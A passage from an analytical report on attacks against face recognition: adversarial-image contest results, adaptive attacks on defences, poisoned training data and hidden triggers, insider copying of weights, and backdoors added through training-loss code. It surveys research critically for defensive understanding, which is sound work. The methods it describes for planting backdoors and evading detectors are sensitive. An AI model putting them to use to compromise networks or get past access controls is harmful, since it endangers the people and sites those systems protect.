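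Adversarial training did worse here than no defence at all, although Yang and colleagues found it the most robust defence. Such training doesn't usually cover warping and attribute edits, which might explain a small benefit but not a worse result. Deb and colleagues say that the training constrains ArcFace's embeddings, but they did not test this explanation. They were also comparing their own method with other people's, so this table is weak evidence against adversarial training in general.

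Larger changes to an image are easier for FaceGuard to detect but harder for it to remove.

### Asking several networks

A system could also require two or more networks to agree before the door opens. This should stop some impersonation attacks, because different networks rely on different parts of the face.

Huang's transfer rates for AdvFaceGAN give an idea of the limits of requiring recognisers to agree, although he did not test this defence. A door that also required MobileFace to agree would have stopped at least 30.5% of the pictures from the generator he trained with FaceNet alone, but perhaps under 9% of those from the one he trained with four recognisers. An attacker can therefore weaken the defence by training a generator with several recognisers.

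Requiring the networks to agree also makes dodging easier, since the attacker has to fool only one of them. The painted chevrons made FaceNet miss about half of genuine pairs, so a system that also required a match from a second network would have missed at least as many. A watchlist system could instead raise an alert when either network finds a match, but this would produce more false alerts.

### The 2025 challenge

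In 2025, the Portuguese authentication company Youverse and a robotics institute at the University of Coimbra ran a contest for defences against altered face images, as part of the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). According to Biometric Update's *IJCB’s facial recognition adversarial attack challenge kicks off* (2025), the contest opened on 17 March and offered prizes of up to $3,500 for open-source solutions. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) records ten requests for the data and gives results for five teams.

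The contest had two tracks, detection and resilience. Detection entries had to label individual images as clean or altered. Resilience entries were complete face recognition systems that had to keep matching people correctly under attack.

The organisers supplied faces from two public collections, CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild, along with copies altered by ten attacks. They computed the attacks on a public ArcFace network, which served as the attacker's substitute model, and did not attack the entries directly. The contest therefore measured resistance to attacks transferred from another network.

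The private test used good-quality photographs like those in visa applications, with 11,000 genuine pairs and 100,000 pairs of different people. It included four attacks:

- SI-FGSM, which combines gradients from several scaled versions of a picture
- PI-FGSM, which concentrates its changes in patches
- a grid of black lines over the face
- changes to the most significant bits of the pixel values, which leave obvious marks.

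Only PI-FGSM was also in the training data. Tremoço and colleagues give no numerical limit on how visible a change could be. Anyone looking at the picture would notice the last two attacks.

These are the detection results, in order of the final ranking. BioLab entered twice, and its second entry tied with Team-Roma.

| Entry | Altered pictures missed | Clean pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
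| BioLab, first entry | 0.19% | 3.47% |
| BioLab, second entry | 0.16% | 16.98% |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% |

BioLab won with a small network trained to classify pictures by which of the ten attacks had produced them. The team added up the scores for all ten attacks to decide whether a picture was altered. Team-Roma gave its network several processed versions of each picture, including compressed and greyscale copies. SaeidUCC's detector labelled every picture as unaltered.

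The winning defence would still cause problems in practice. If one traveller in 10,000 presented an altered picture, a gate using this defence would flag about 347 honest travellers for each attacker.

Detectors performed worst on the black grid. Team-Roma's detector scored 0.77 on it and 0.99 over all four attacks, where 1 means the detector always ranks an altered picture as more suspicious than a clean one, and 0.5 means guessing. A detector trained to find faint computed noise can evidently miss a pattern that a guard would see at once.

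Team-Roma won the resilience track with FaceNet and a Gaussian blur applied to every picture. Gradient Ascent used a restoration network to remove noise before recognition, and SaeidUCC used adversarial training. Gradient Ascent's second entry performed almost the same as its first, so it is not in the table. The first row shows the equal error rate on clean pictures, and the other rows show how often each attack succeeded.

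| Test | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures, equal error rate | 4.1% | 12.9% | 39.2% |
| Dodging, black grid | 71.1% | 73.2% | 53.8% |
| Dodging, changed bits | 81.8% | 99.95% | 95.0% |
| Dodging, PI-FGSM | 40.6% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Dodging, SI-FGSM | 14.0% | 20.8% | 41.3% |
| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 19.8% | 13.9% | 46.8% |
| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6.1% | 10.9% | 47.1% |

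The organisers ranked entries by (1 − equal error rate under attack) × (1 − attack success rate). Team-Roma scored 0.51, Gradient Ascent 0.42 and SaeidUCC 0.24.

Tremoço and colleagues credit the blur for much of Team-Roma's success, but they report no test of the same network without it. Attacks computed on ArcFace may also transfer poorly to a network as different as FaceNet. Team-Roma also had the advantage of a network already trained on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of nearly half a million photographs, although the rules apparently limited teams to the supplied data.

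SaeidUCC's result is weak evidence about adversarial training, because a network with an equal error rate of 39% on clean pictures can barely recognise faces. The contest therefore doesn't settle Yang and colleagues' disagreement with Deb and colleagues.

Tremoço and colleagues conclude that dodging is generally easier than impersonation. The overall scores exaggerate the difference because only the dodging tests included the grid and the changed bits. With the two attacks used for both purposes, dodging still succeeded about twice as often as impersonation against Team-Roma and Gradient Ascent. Successful dodging would matter mainly for watchlists.

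The contest is a poor guide to deployed products because it had so few entries and none was named as a commercial recogniser. Its results show that a defence can resist unfamiliar gradient attacks but still fail when the image is crudely damaged.

### Attackers who know the defence

FaceGuard's tests and the 2025 challenge both used attacks computed without regard to the defence. A real attacker may know what the defence is, particularly if the vendor has published it or an insider has described it. Such an attacker can include it in the calculation. To impersonate someone despite a purifier P and a detector D, the attacker would look for the picture x′ that gives the highest value of

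S(P(x′)) − c · D(x′)

where S is the similarity to the victim, D gives a higher score to more suspicious pictures, and c sets how much avoiding detection matters. A defence that has only faced attacks on S(x′) has not faced this one.

Some defences also look strong only because they spoil the attacker's gradient. If a system rounds each pixel from 256 brightness levels to 8, most tiny changes don't alter the rounded picture. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so a simple gradient attack fails. Pictures that fool the network still exist, and an attacker may find them using a substitute network without the rounding. Blur has a similar weakness, because attackers can use expectation over transformation to prepare patterns that survive it. Tremoço and colleagues therefore warn that input processing and adversarial training are often insufficient against attackers who adapt.

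*FACESEC* (2021) shows how much an attacker can gain from knowledge of the recogniser alone. In one set of tests on a closed-set system, dodging patterns on a face mask succeeded 26% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the system. The rate was 32% if the attacker knew the training data, 63% if they knew the network's architecture and 100% if they knew everything, as an engineer who can read the weights would. In another set, the rates were 30%, 42%, 83% and 100%, in the same order.

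Deb and colleagues normally train their generator to fool a separate discriminator. When they trained it to fool the detector instead, the detector's accuracy on AdvFaces pictures fell to 50%. This came close to an accidental test of an informed attacker, but it was a failure of training rather than an attack on the finished detector, which had learned from different examples. The result suggests that a detector with high accuracy against fixed attacks may not keep that accuracy against an attacker who can practise against it.

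A more recent defence, *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), moves the camera and combines several views of a scene. A second network chooses each new viewpoint to reduce uncertainty about the answer, measured by entropy. If the first view leaves two people equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, and if the next view makes one of them 95% likely, it falls to about 0.29 bits. A printed pattern has to keep fooling the system from viewpoints that the system chooses, while the real face stays consistent across them.

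The team reports a 95% reduction in attack success across a range of tasks, including face recognition, object classification and driving, so the figure is not specific to faces. They also say the method holds against attackers who adapt to it. A door system with a fixed camera would have to prompt people to turn their heads instead.

### Liveness and injection checks

Injection detection checks that a video came from the system's own camera. Like liveness detection, it can help without recognising an adversarial perturbation. It can reject a computed image file because of how the file arrived, regardless of its content. The attacker then has to work in front of the camera, where printing and blur spoil fine patterns and a liveness check should catch printed photographs and masks.

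A living person in patterned glasses or face paint could pass both checks, because the face and the camera are real. The checks also do not protect against an altered passport photograph that an applicant is allowed to upload.

Test results for these checks therefore support only narrow conclusions. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection, covers fakes shown to the camera, so it does not cover a perturbation in an injected file. A printed adversarial pattern could fall within its scope, but a pass is evidence only about the kinds of fake that the testers used. NIST's evaluations also cover presentation attacks but, according to Tremoço and colleagues, do not explicitly address adversarial machine learning. Passing an injection test would likewise show that a system can spot a false video source, but would reveal little about how its face recogniser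 handles a computed pattern.

Research contests have begun to combine the threats. For a challenge at the sixth Face Anti-Spoofing Workshop in 2025, the organisers applied 14 physical and 40 digital attack methods to recordings of 2,875 people, and 137 teams took part. "Digital" can also mean ordinary face swaps, so a good overall score would not establish resistance to perturbations. A fingerprint contest the same year planned a more specific test of every entry, using physical fakes designed to mislead the liveness detector, according to *Competitions*, a list from the International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR).

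Face liveness detectors also need that kind of test, because Cao and colleagues fooled one with coloured light. An insider who helps train a detector could also plant a backdoor in it.

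## Poisoned training images and hidden triggers, from 2017

An insider can also tamper with the images used to train a face recognition system. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a company that replaces its door badges with face recognition. Someone on the team that collects the photographs adds a few dozen pictures to the training set. Once the network has trained on them, anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses can enter as an employee with access to most of the building.

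Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. Here it creates a backdoor, and the glasses are the trigger.

### A few dozen pictures among 600,000

The attacker uses an image editor to add the same pair of glasses to photographs of many different people, and labels all of them with the privileged employee's name. The faces have nothing else in common, so the easiest way for the network to reduce its loss on them is to link the glasses to the name. Hardly anyone else in the training set wears those glasses, so the link doesn't interfere with recognising ordinary faces.

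Chen and colleagues tested this attack on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. They assumed the attacker knew nothing about the network or the other training pictures. They counted an attack as successful only if the network assigned the target's name a probability above 0.85.

| Pictures added to the training set, all under the target's name | Number | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly noisy copies of one photograph of somebody else | 5 | 100% |
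| Different faces wearing the same medium-sized glasses | 57 | About 90% |
| Different faces under a faint cartoon of Hello Kitty | 115 | 83.0% |
| Different faces under a faint random pattern | 115 | 97.4% |

For the cartoon and the random pattern, these rates depend on a stronger overlay in the test than in the training pictures.

The result with five pictures is limited because the test pictures were further noisy copies of the same photograph, so the network only had to memorise one image. The experiment doesn't show that the attack would work on a new photograph of the attacker, which a door camera would take each time. The result with 57 pictures, about one training picture in 10,000, is more useful because the attack worked on many different faces.

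The choice of glasses also affected the attack's success rate. When the team made the glasses in the training pictures nearly transparent, 57 pictures with purple sunglasses gave a success rate above 90%, but 57 with large black-framed glasses gave only 7.25%. The sunglasses cover more of the area around the eyes, which probably makes them easier to learn. With 577 pictures, every version had a success rate above 90%.

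The clean network identified 97.83% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The networks poisoned with glasses scored between 97.5% and 98.0%, and other glasses never set off the backdoor. A team that only measures accuracy on ordinary photographs before release would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

Chen and colleagues also tried three simple defences. Counting the pictures under each name didn't help, because the counts were already very uneven. Discarding the 5% of pictures that differed most from the average picture removed none of the poisoned ones. Starting from a ready-made network and retraining only its last layer made the sunglasses harder to learn, and the attack then needed 230 poisoned pictures to succeed more than 90% of the time. But with the random pattern, 11 were enough for a 99.9% success rate.

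They describe the insider's part as easy, but they did not test whether a real data team would notice the extra pictures.

A few months earlier, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) had demonstrated backdoors planted by an attacker who trains the network for a customer or publishes one for others to reuse. Its road-sign classifier identified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a special sticker. A backdoor in its American sign detector survived retraining for another task, where the trigger lowered accuracy by 25% on average. A developer who starts from somebody else's weights may therefore inherit a backdoor. Chen and colleagues' attacker needs much less access and only has to add pictures to the training data.

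### Right and wrong names

In Chen and colleagues' poison-label method, the attacker puts the trigger on pictures of various people and changes the labels to the target's name. Anyone who compares the faces with the names could spot the mismatch.

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures of the target, so every label is correct and checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack. A reviewer might still notice that one person wears the same unusual glasses in many photographs. The attack is usually harder because the network can already recognise the target by their face, which makes it less likely to learn the trigger.

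### Triggers that people can wear

Because a photograph with glasses edited in differs from one of a person wearing them, Chen and colleagues photographed five friends, each from five angles, wearing a real pair of sunglasses and a real pair of reading glasses. The backdoor worked only when the training set included real photographs as well as edited ones, so they added four friends' photographs to the training set and tested on the fifth friend's.

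With 20 real and 20 edited pictures in the training set, the sunglasses worked in every photograph of two of the five friends. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned pictures. With the reading glasses and 80 poisoned pictures, the success rate was at least 20% for everyone. Each person had only five test photographs per pair of glasses, so 20% means one success.

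Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2021) ran a larger study in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, using seven objects as triggers and 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers. They found that physical triggers could work very well, but their position mattered. Earrings worked poorly, apparently because the network relied mostly on the central features of the face. Four defences designed for digital triggers failed against the physical ones.

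*FaceHack* (2020), by Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, used changes to the face itself as triggers, rather than objects. The researchers made these changes with social-media filters or by having people move their facial muscles. Many detection methods look for a small pattern that is the same in every poisoned picture, but these changes spread across the face and differ from person to person. A guard would have nothing to notice either. The researchers reported that the backdoor did not harm the network's normal performance. However, honest people could accidentally set it off by making the same expression.

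### Pictures that nobody in the company took

Poisoned pictures can also come from outside the company. Some public image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures from those addresses. If the owner of a listed website lets its domain name expire, someone else can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that they could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large image collections for $60 by buying expired domains. If a face dataset were distributed as a list of links to photographs, someone who bought an expired site on the list would control the pictures there but not the names attached to them, and could poison only the names with links to that site. The buyer would still have part of the access that Chen and colleagues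 assumed an employee had.

### From a name to a place

The networks in Chen and colleagues' experiments were closed-set, and the attacker chose a target from the people in the training set. In an open-set system, linking the glasses to a name from the training set is useless on its own, because nobody at the office is enrolled under that name.

However, the loss pulled every face in those glasses towards the same centre during training, and the finished network may still embed such faces close together, in a region where few ordinary faces lie. In an all-to-one attack, the enrolled accomplice's record comes from that region, so anyone who wears the same trigger can match it.

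With two numbers per face, suppose the accomplice enrols at the office door in the glasses and the system stores (−0.96, 0.28). An outsider without the glasses has the embedding (0.28, 0.96), and the similarity is

−0.96 × 0.28 + 0.28 × 0.96 = 0

When the outsider puts on the glasses, the backdoor moves the embedding to (−0.80, 0.60), and the similarity becomes

0.96 × 0.80 + 0.28 × 0.60 ≈ 0.94

This is far above the match threshold of 0.40, so the door opens.

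The outsider enters under the accomplice's name, as if using a borrowed badge, and the door log records the entry as the accomplice's. The attack doesn't let the outsider choose which colleague to impersonate. The accomplice probably has to wear the glasses at the door too, unless they have a second record.

### Is poisoned data enough?

*Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* (Voth, Dane and colleagues, 2025) found that existing backdoor methods worked in simple closed-set tasks but did poorly in open-set recognition. It proposed a new training loss, Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss, to make open-set networks learn backdoors. Le Roux and colleagues point out that using this loss requires an attacker to control the training as well as some of the data. A contractor who labels pictures doesn't normally control the training.

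The older methods may have failed partly because those networks were trained on only 5 to 100 people. One ArcFace network, trained on 100 people with a hat as the trigger, failed to match 41% of ordinary genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in 1,000, which is too many errors for practical use even without a backdoor.

Le Roux and colleagues trained networks on thousands of people and found that poisoned data alone was enough. They used three kinds of trigger: a small square patch, a patterned mask, and faint stripes across the whole face. They then took pairs of different people who both had the trigger and measured how often the network matched them. These are the results for MobileFaceNet, a small network designed for phones, on seven test collections:

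| Trigger | Poison-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 100% | 0.1% to 3.5% |
| Stripes over the face | 100% | 25% to 62% |
| Patterned mask | 100% | 100% |

Checking every name against its face would therefore have prevented the small-patch attack but not the mask attack. The network may have learned the mask even from correctly labelled pictures because the mask hides much of the face, which the network would otherwise use to identify the person.

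The team also tested lower poison rates, using the small patch and poison-label poisoning. At a rate of 0.0005, or 500 pictures per million, the trigger still worked in at least 99.5% of pairs on every collection. At 0.0001, or 100 pictures per million, it worked in at most 4.2%.

Le Roux and colleagues attribute the sudden drop to training in batches. At the lower rate, many batches contain no poisoned picture, and the network seems to lose the trigger before the next poisoned picture comes up. If so, the minimum share of poisoned pictures depends on how the developer trains the network. Chen and colleagues' attack worked even though their 57 pictures were also about 0.0001 of the training set. Perhaps the sunglasses were easier to learn than a small patch, or the different kind of network they trained made the difference.

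Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 0.01% of a dataset for $60, but poisoning at that rate would not have been enough to plant the patch in MobileFaceNet.

In a large training set, the poisoned pictures may also be easier to find than their small share suggests. Deng and colleagues' largest set had 5.8 million pictures of 85,000 people, or about 68 each. A poisoning rate of 0.0005 would put 2,900 extra pictures under one name, which a count of pictures per name could reveal. Spreading the pictures over many names would avoid this, but the network would then have no single centre to pull them towards.

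### Doing without the accomplice

The attack would be far more dangerous if the trigger matched people who had enrolled normally. Le Roux and colleagues tried to train such "master face" backdoors in two ways. In one, they put the trigger on random pictures and shuffled the names so no single person became the target. In the other, they changed the loss to pull triggered embeddings towards those of many ordinary people, which requires control of training.

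Neither worked well. The best result was 15.2%, for the stripes with GhostFaceNetV2 on a collection that compares frontal faces with profiles. GhostFaceNetV2 was the least accurate of the five embedding networks by most of their measures. It got about 7% of the ordinary pairs in that collection wrong, so some of the 15.2% may be mistakes it would have made anyway. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, the same network and trigger reached only 0.9%.

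This is good news for defenders, although the failure of two methods doesn't prove that no method works. The failure also fits the geometry of embeddings, because people's embeddings point in many different directions. A single point can't be close to all of them unless the network also confuses ordinary people with each other.

### One poisoned network in a complete system

At a door controlled by face recognition, a face carrying the trigger must pass the detector, the alignment step and the antispoofer before it reaches the embedding network. Le Roux and colleagues tried 15 attack scenarios across their twenty complete systems. The scenarios targeted detectors, antispoofers and embedding networks, but compromised only one network at a time. They studied impersonation but not dodging.

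Their main measure is the survival rate, which estimates how often a triggered face passes every stage and produces the false match:

survival rate = share detected × share accepted as live × share matched

The table shows two attacks, both using poison-label data, on MobileFaceNet in a system with AENet as its antispoofer. For the first stage, the calculation uses average precision, a score for how well the detector finds faces, as if it were the share of faces detected.

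| Stage | Stripes over the face | Small patch |
|---|---|---|
| Detector finds the face | 94.2% | 99.0% |
| Antispoofer accepts it as live | 79.4% | 20.5% |
| Embedding network matches it | 95.3% | 97.8% |
| Survival rate | 71.3% | 19.8% |

For the patch, the product is 0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978 ≈ 0.198. The backdoor worked almost perfectly, but the antispoofer stopped about four out of five faces before they reached the backdoored model. The antispoofer was not designed to detect backdoors, but it may have treated the patch as a sign of a printed or edited picture.

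The formula includes only one pass through the detector and antispoofer, although the accomplice normally has to pass them too when enrolling. If each person had one attempt and their chances were independent, the patch would succeed about 4% of the time and the stripes about 53%. If the accomplice can keep trying until enrolment succeeds, most of the difference from the formula's results disappears.

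These figures come from training sets in which 5% of the pictures were poisoned, a hundred times the lowest rate that worked. The team tested the lower rates only on the embedding network, not in the complete system. The network learned the patch nearly as well at 0.05%, so the patch would probably do about as well in the complete system at that rate.

### A mislabelled column

The table that gives these survival rates probably mislabels a column. It lists 96.0% under "false rejection" for the clean antispoofer, which would mean that AENet turned away nearly every honest employee. An earlier version of the paper calls the same column false acceptance, and its discussion treats the low rate for patches as a fall from that high rate. The figures probably mean that AENet accepted 96.0% of ordinary live faces and 20.5% of those with the patch, and so did not break down inside the assembled system.

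The column for the embedding network seems to have the same problem. It lists 3.7% for the clean MobileFaceNet and 99.6% for a poisoned network that matched almost everyone to everyone. The second figure makes sense only if the column counts false matches. If so, the clean system matched 3.7% of pairs of different people with no trigger, or about one stranger in 27. A threshold that lenient would make a face recognition door lock nearly useless, and a stricter one might stop some of the attacks.

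### How much does the backdoor add?

The stripes still caused many false matches when the team poisoned only the antispoofer and left the embedding network clean. That result is a baseline for estimating how much a backdoor in the embedding network adds. All the systems below use the same detector and AENet, and the figures are the share of pairs of different people that matched.

| Embedding network | Clean network, no trigger | Clean network, both with stripes | Backdoored network, both with stripes |
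|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 0.7% | 21.0% | 48.0% |
| ResNet50 | 1.8% | 64.7% | 95.6% |
| MobileFaceNet | 3.7% | 89.6% | 95.3% |
| GhostFaceNetV2 | 4.4% | 66.6% | 96.1% |
| RobFaceNet | 14.0% | 95.5% | 95.7% |

The backdoor added only about six percentage points for MobileFaceNet and practically nothing for RobFaceNet, because the stripes had already made different people look alike to these networks. The comparison is rough because the antispoofer tests used spoofed faces, but the gap between networks is large. IRSE50, which confused the fewest ordinary pairs, was also the least affected by the stripes.

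With a small patch, the backdoor accounts for nearly all the matches. A clean MobileFaceNet matched 2.9% of pairs with a similar patch, while the backdoored one matched 97.8%.

The stripes are also hard to produce in front of a real camera because they cover the whole face, as Le Roux and colleagues acknowledged in the earlier version of their paper. An attacker could add them digitally in an injection attack, but could then often feed in a picture of the accomplice instead, without poisoning anything. The 71.3% is therefore mainly a laboratory result, and the rates for patches, glasses and masks are a better guide to what an attacker could do in person.

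### Poisoning the detector or the antispoofer

Attacks on the earlier stages can also produce a false match at the end. Le Roux and colleagues used two attacks on the detector. In one, a landmark shift attack, the trigger makes the detector report the eyes, nose and mouth as if the head were tilted by 30 degrees. The alignment step then corrects for this tilt, which leaves an upright face crooked. The embedding network may give two crooked faces similar embeddings, even if they belong to different people.

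In a face generation attack, the detector reports a face where there is only a printed pattern. If the accomplice enrols with that pattern and the outsider later shows it, the system compares two pictures of the same pattern, so they match.

To attack the antispoofer, the team added triggers to training images of fakes and changed their labels from "spoof" to "live". A printed photograph or replayed video with the trigger then passes the liveness check.

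The next table gives survival rates for two systems that differ only in their antispoofer. Both use MobileFaceNet as the embedding network, and one uses MobileNetV2 as its antispoofer.

| Poisoned network | Attack | With AENet | With MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Landmark shift, stripes | 93.4% | 0.9% |
| Detector | Landmark shift, solid patch | 29.4% | 0.6% |
| Detector | Face generation, stripes | 71.8% | 73.5% |
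| Detector | Face generation, solid patch | 32.5% | 1.9% |
| Antispoofer | Stripes | 82.5% | 79.9% |
| Antispoofer | Glasses | 52.5% | 40.3% |
| Antispoofer | Small patch | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Embedding network | Stripes | 71.3% | 68.4% |
| Embedding network | Patterned mask | 19.7% | 23.5% |
| Embedding network | Small patch | 19.8% | 20.8% |

The most successful attack in the table almost always fails when MobileNetV2, the other antispoofer, replaces AENet. AENet accepted 97.6% of the crooked striped faces, while MobileNetV2 accepted 1.6%. Le Roux and colleagues conclude that a single backdoor is enough to hijack a complete system. That is true of many of their systems, but an attack's success rate on one system does little to predict its success rate on another, even if the two differ in a single component.

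The glasses were the most effective of the easily worn triggers because they got past the antispoofer, which stopped the patches. A company that checks only its embedding network for backdoors would miss one in the antispoofer. Industrial antispoofers may be harder to attack, though. The team used simple two-output networks because it had little access to the industry's best methods and private data, and it names this as one of the study's main limitations.

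When a check on picture quality was added, the survival rate for the stripes fell from 71.3% to 29.8%, but the rate for the small patch apparently rose from 19.8% to 51.3%. An extra filter can only remove faces, so the two tests must have used different pictures or settings. The figures show that many triggered faces can pass a quality check, but not how much the check helps.

Assembling a complete system can also expose problems that tests of a single network miss. One poisoned version of GhostFaceNetV2 had normal accuracy on its own, but in several complete systems it matched nearly every pair of faces. The team suspects that the grey borders left by the alignment step activated the backdoor on every picture. A brief test of the finished system with a few ordinary employees would have caught this, because the system would have matched them with one another.

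### A sticky note in front of a camera

Le Roux and colleagues chose a beige sticky note as the trigger for a physical test. They digitally added 20 photographs of the note, taken at different angles, to images of faces and used these to poison MobileFaceNet's training data. The backdoor worked every time on digital images.

The researchers then photographed ten people with the note nine times over two days, which gave more than 50 pairs of different people per day. About 70% of the attempts got through the complete system when both photographs came from the same day, compared with about 20% when they came from different days. They attribute the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting. The backdoor also failed when a hand covered two or more sides of the note, or when somebody crossed it out with a pen.

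The lower rate is more realistic because an accomplice would usually enrol on a different day from the outsider's visit. A one-in-five rate is still serious at an unattended door that allows repeated attempts. If the attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed about 67% of the time. The attempts would share the same lighting, however, so the true figure is probably lower.

The two attacks on the detector gave very different results when their triggers were printed on paper. Face generation triggers survived over 95% of the time if both people used the same pattern, though the team doesn't report the number of attempts. In the landmark shift attack, the landmarks flickered between their true and false positions, and the team didn't calculate a survival rate.

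### A disguise instead of a backdoor

An all-to-one attack needs an accomplice who enrols in disguise. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) introduced FIBA, an attack that needs only that accomplice. The attacker computes a pattern that makes a clean embedding network give similar embeddings to everyone who wears it on their face. After the accomplice enrols wearing the pattern, other people can wear it to match the accomplice's record. The attack corrupts only the database of enrolled faces, not the training data or the networks.

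Le Roux and colleagues tested FIBA with a pattern computed on different networks from the ones they attacked. In the system with AENet, the survival rate was

97.6% × 24.9% × 97.1% ≈ 23.6%

This is slightly better than the small patch (19.8%) and the mask (19.7%), both of which required poisoning the embedding network. With MobileNetV2 as the antispoofer, FIBA reached 26.0%, again slightly better than both.

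Poisoning the training data allows a smaller trigger. FIBA's pattern covers much more of the face than a patch or a sticky note, so a clerk supervising enrolment should easily notice it. But if people enrol at home on their own phones and nobody checks the pictures, the accomplice has little reason to tamper with the training data as well.

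## Attacks through code, weights and settings, from 2020

An attacker with a helper inside the company may not need an enrolled accomplice or poisoned pictures. Engineers, testers and administrators work with the code, the trained networks and the settings every day. How much an insider can help depends on which of these they can read and which they can change.

### Copying the stored network

An attacker needs only read access to the weights to compute gradients, which turns a black-box target into a white-box one. They can then tune a perturbation, a pair of glasses or a generator like McAfee's against the release candidate itself, and test the result offline as often as they like. None of this changes the deployed network, so inspecting it would not reveal the attack.

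The value of the copy depends on how well an outsider could do without it, by transferring attacks from another model. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (2023) directly compares the two approaches for impersonation. The researchers used full access to ArcFace to alter pictures, then tried the same pictures on nine other face networks.

| Attack computed on ArcFace | Success on ArcFace | Success on the other nine networks |
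|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 97.5% | 12.4% to 44.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 99.9% | 25.4% to 61.7% |
| Sticker | 100% | 8.9% to 21.4% |
| Face mask | 100% | 9.3% to 22.6% |
| Edited facial attributes | 99.7% | 27.6% to 80.5% |

When attackers had the network's weights, every method worked nearly every time. Without the weights, projected gradient descent failed more than half the time on seven of the nine networks. Success rates fell most for stickers and masks, the attacks a person could wear.

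Attacks with repeated steps tend to overfit, according to earlier work that *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) reviews. The changes exploit details of one architecture that other networks don't share. Outsiders can reduce this overfitting by randomly resizing the picture at each step or by using three substitute networks at once, as Ahmadieh and Karimian did.

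Unlike an insider with the model file, outside attackers also have to guess which substitute resembles the target. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2024), eight attacks computed on the network IR152 fooled the related IRSE50 in 39% to 62% of attempts, but FaceNet in only 14% to 28%.

In an older test, impersonation did not transfer to a second network. *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks* (2020) tested 10,000 impersonation pictures computed on VGG-Face against AlexNet, which misclassified most of them, but never as the intended victim. Both networks were classifiers, so each picture had to be classified as one particular person, which is probably harder than passing a similarity threshold.

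For dodging, any wrong answer will do, and an outsider's chances vary more. The tests in *FACESEC* separate what the attacker knows, and they cover glasses, stickers and faint changes to the whole picture as well as face masks. These are some of the dodging rates against classifiers of 100 people:

| Network and attack | Knows nothing | Knows the training data | Knows the architecture | Knows everything |
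|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace101, whole picture | 81% | 78% | 86% | 96% |
| ArcFace101, glasses | 3% | 3% | 26% | 98% |
| ArcFace50, stickers | 0% | 1% | 14% | 94% |
| FaceNet, glasses | 13% | 16% | 90% | 100% |

Outsiders who could alter the whole picture succeeded almost as often as insiders. When attackers could only use glasses or stickers, insiders nearly always succeeded, while outsiders nearly always failed. The gap was smaller for open-set networks, where glasses computed with no knowledge of the target still worked 79% of the time on VGGFace and 54% on FaceNet.

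The figure for FaceNet's architecture may be high because the researchers built each classifier by adding a layer to a public network, so a substitute with the same architecture probably started from the same public weights. When a company adapts a public network, outsiders may therefore already have much of what an insider could copy.

Sometimes the target model is more vulnerable to an attack than the substitute model used to develop it. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), a printed patch developed on ArcFace caused ArcFace to misidentify 63.4% of indoor video frames of ten people and FaceNet to misidentify 92.0%.

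A copied recogniser is also less useful if the system has defences that the insider can't read. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use "gray-box" for an attacker who has the undefended model but not the defence. Someone who can copy both can tune a picture against both at once. Their defence trains the network on edits to features such as age and pose. They tested it mainly against attackers with full access, and it raised accuracy under their own attack by up to 28.6%.

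An insider's copy of the network also goes out of date if the company retrains the network on new photographs before release. The insider's picture then has to transfer to the new weights. The architecture column roughly indicates how much less often the attack would succeed, because it covers a substitute with the right design but different training data. For glasses, success falls from 98% to 26% on ArcFace101 but only from 100% to 90% on FaceNet.

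### A second objective in the training code

Someone who can change the training code can alter what the network learns without touching the stored photographs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, studied changes to the code that computes the loss. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. The attacker could be an employee, or an outside contributor to a library that the company uses, and needs to know the task, the likely architectures and the general kind of data.

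During training, the altered code makes extra examples from the pictures in the current batch. It adds a trigger to them, gives them the labels that the attacker wants, and computes a second loss. The training program then receives

loss = α · (ordinary loss) + β · (hidden loss)

and adjusts the weights to reduce it, as it would with any loss.

α and β are hard to choose. If β is too small, the network never learns the hidden task, and if it is too large, the network performs its main task poorly. A blind attacker doesn't control the training, so can't try several values. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore used a known method for training one network on two tasks, which recalculates α and β as training proceeds. Among pairs that add up to 1, it chooses the one that makes the combined gradient as short as possible.

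Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) for the ordinary loss and (0, 2) for the hidden one. Equal weights give a combined gradient of (0.5, 1). A small step against it reduces the ordinary loss at a rate of 0.5 and the hidden loss at a rate of 2, so the hidden task dominates. The shortest combination uses α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, which gives (0.8, 0.4). Both losses then fall at the same rate:

(0.8, 0.4) · (1, 0) = 0.8 and (0.8, 0.4) · (0, 2) = 0.8

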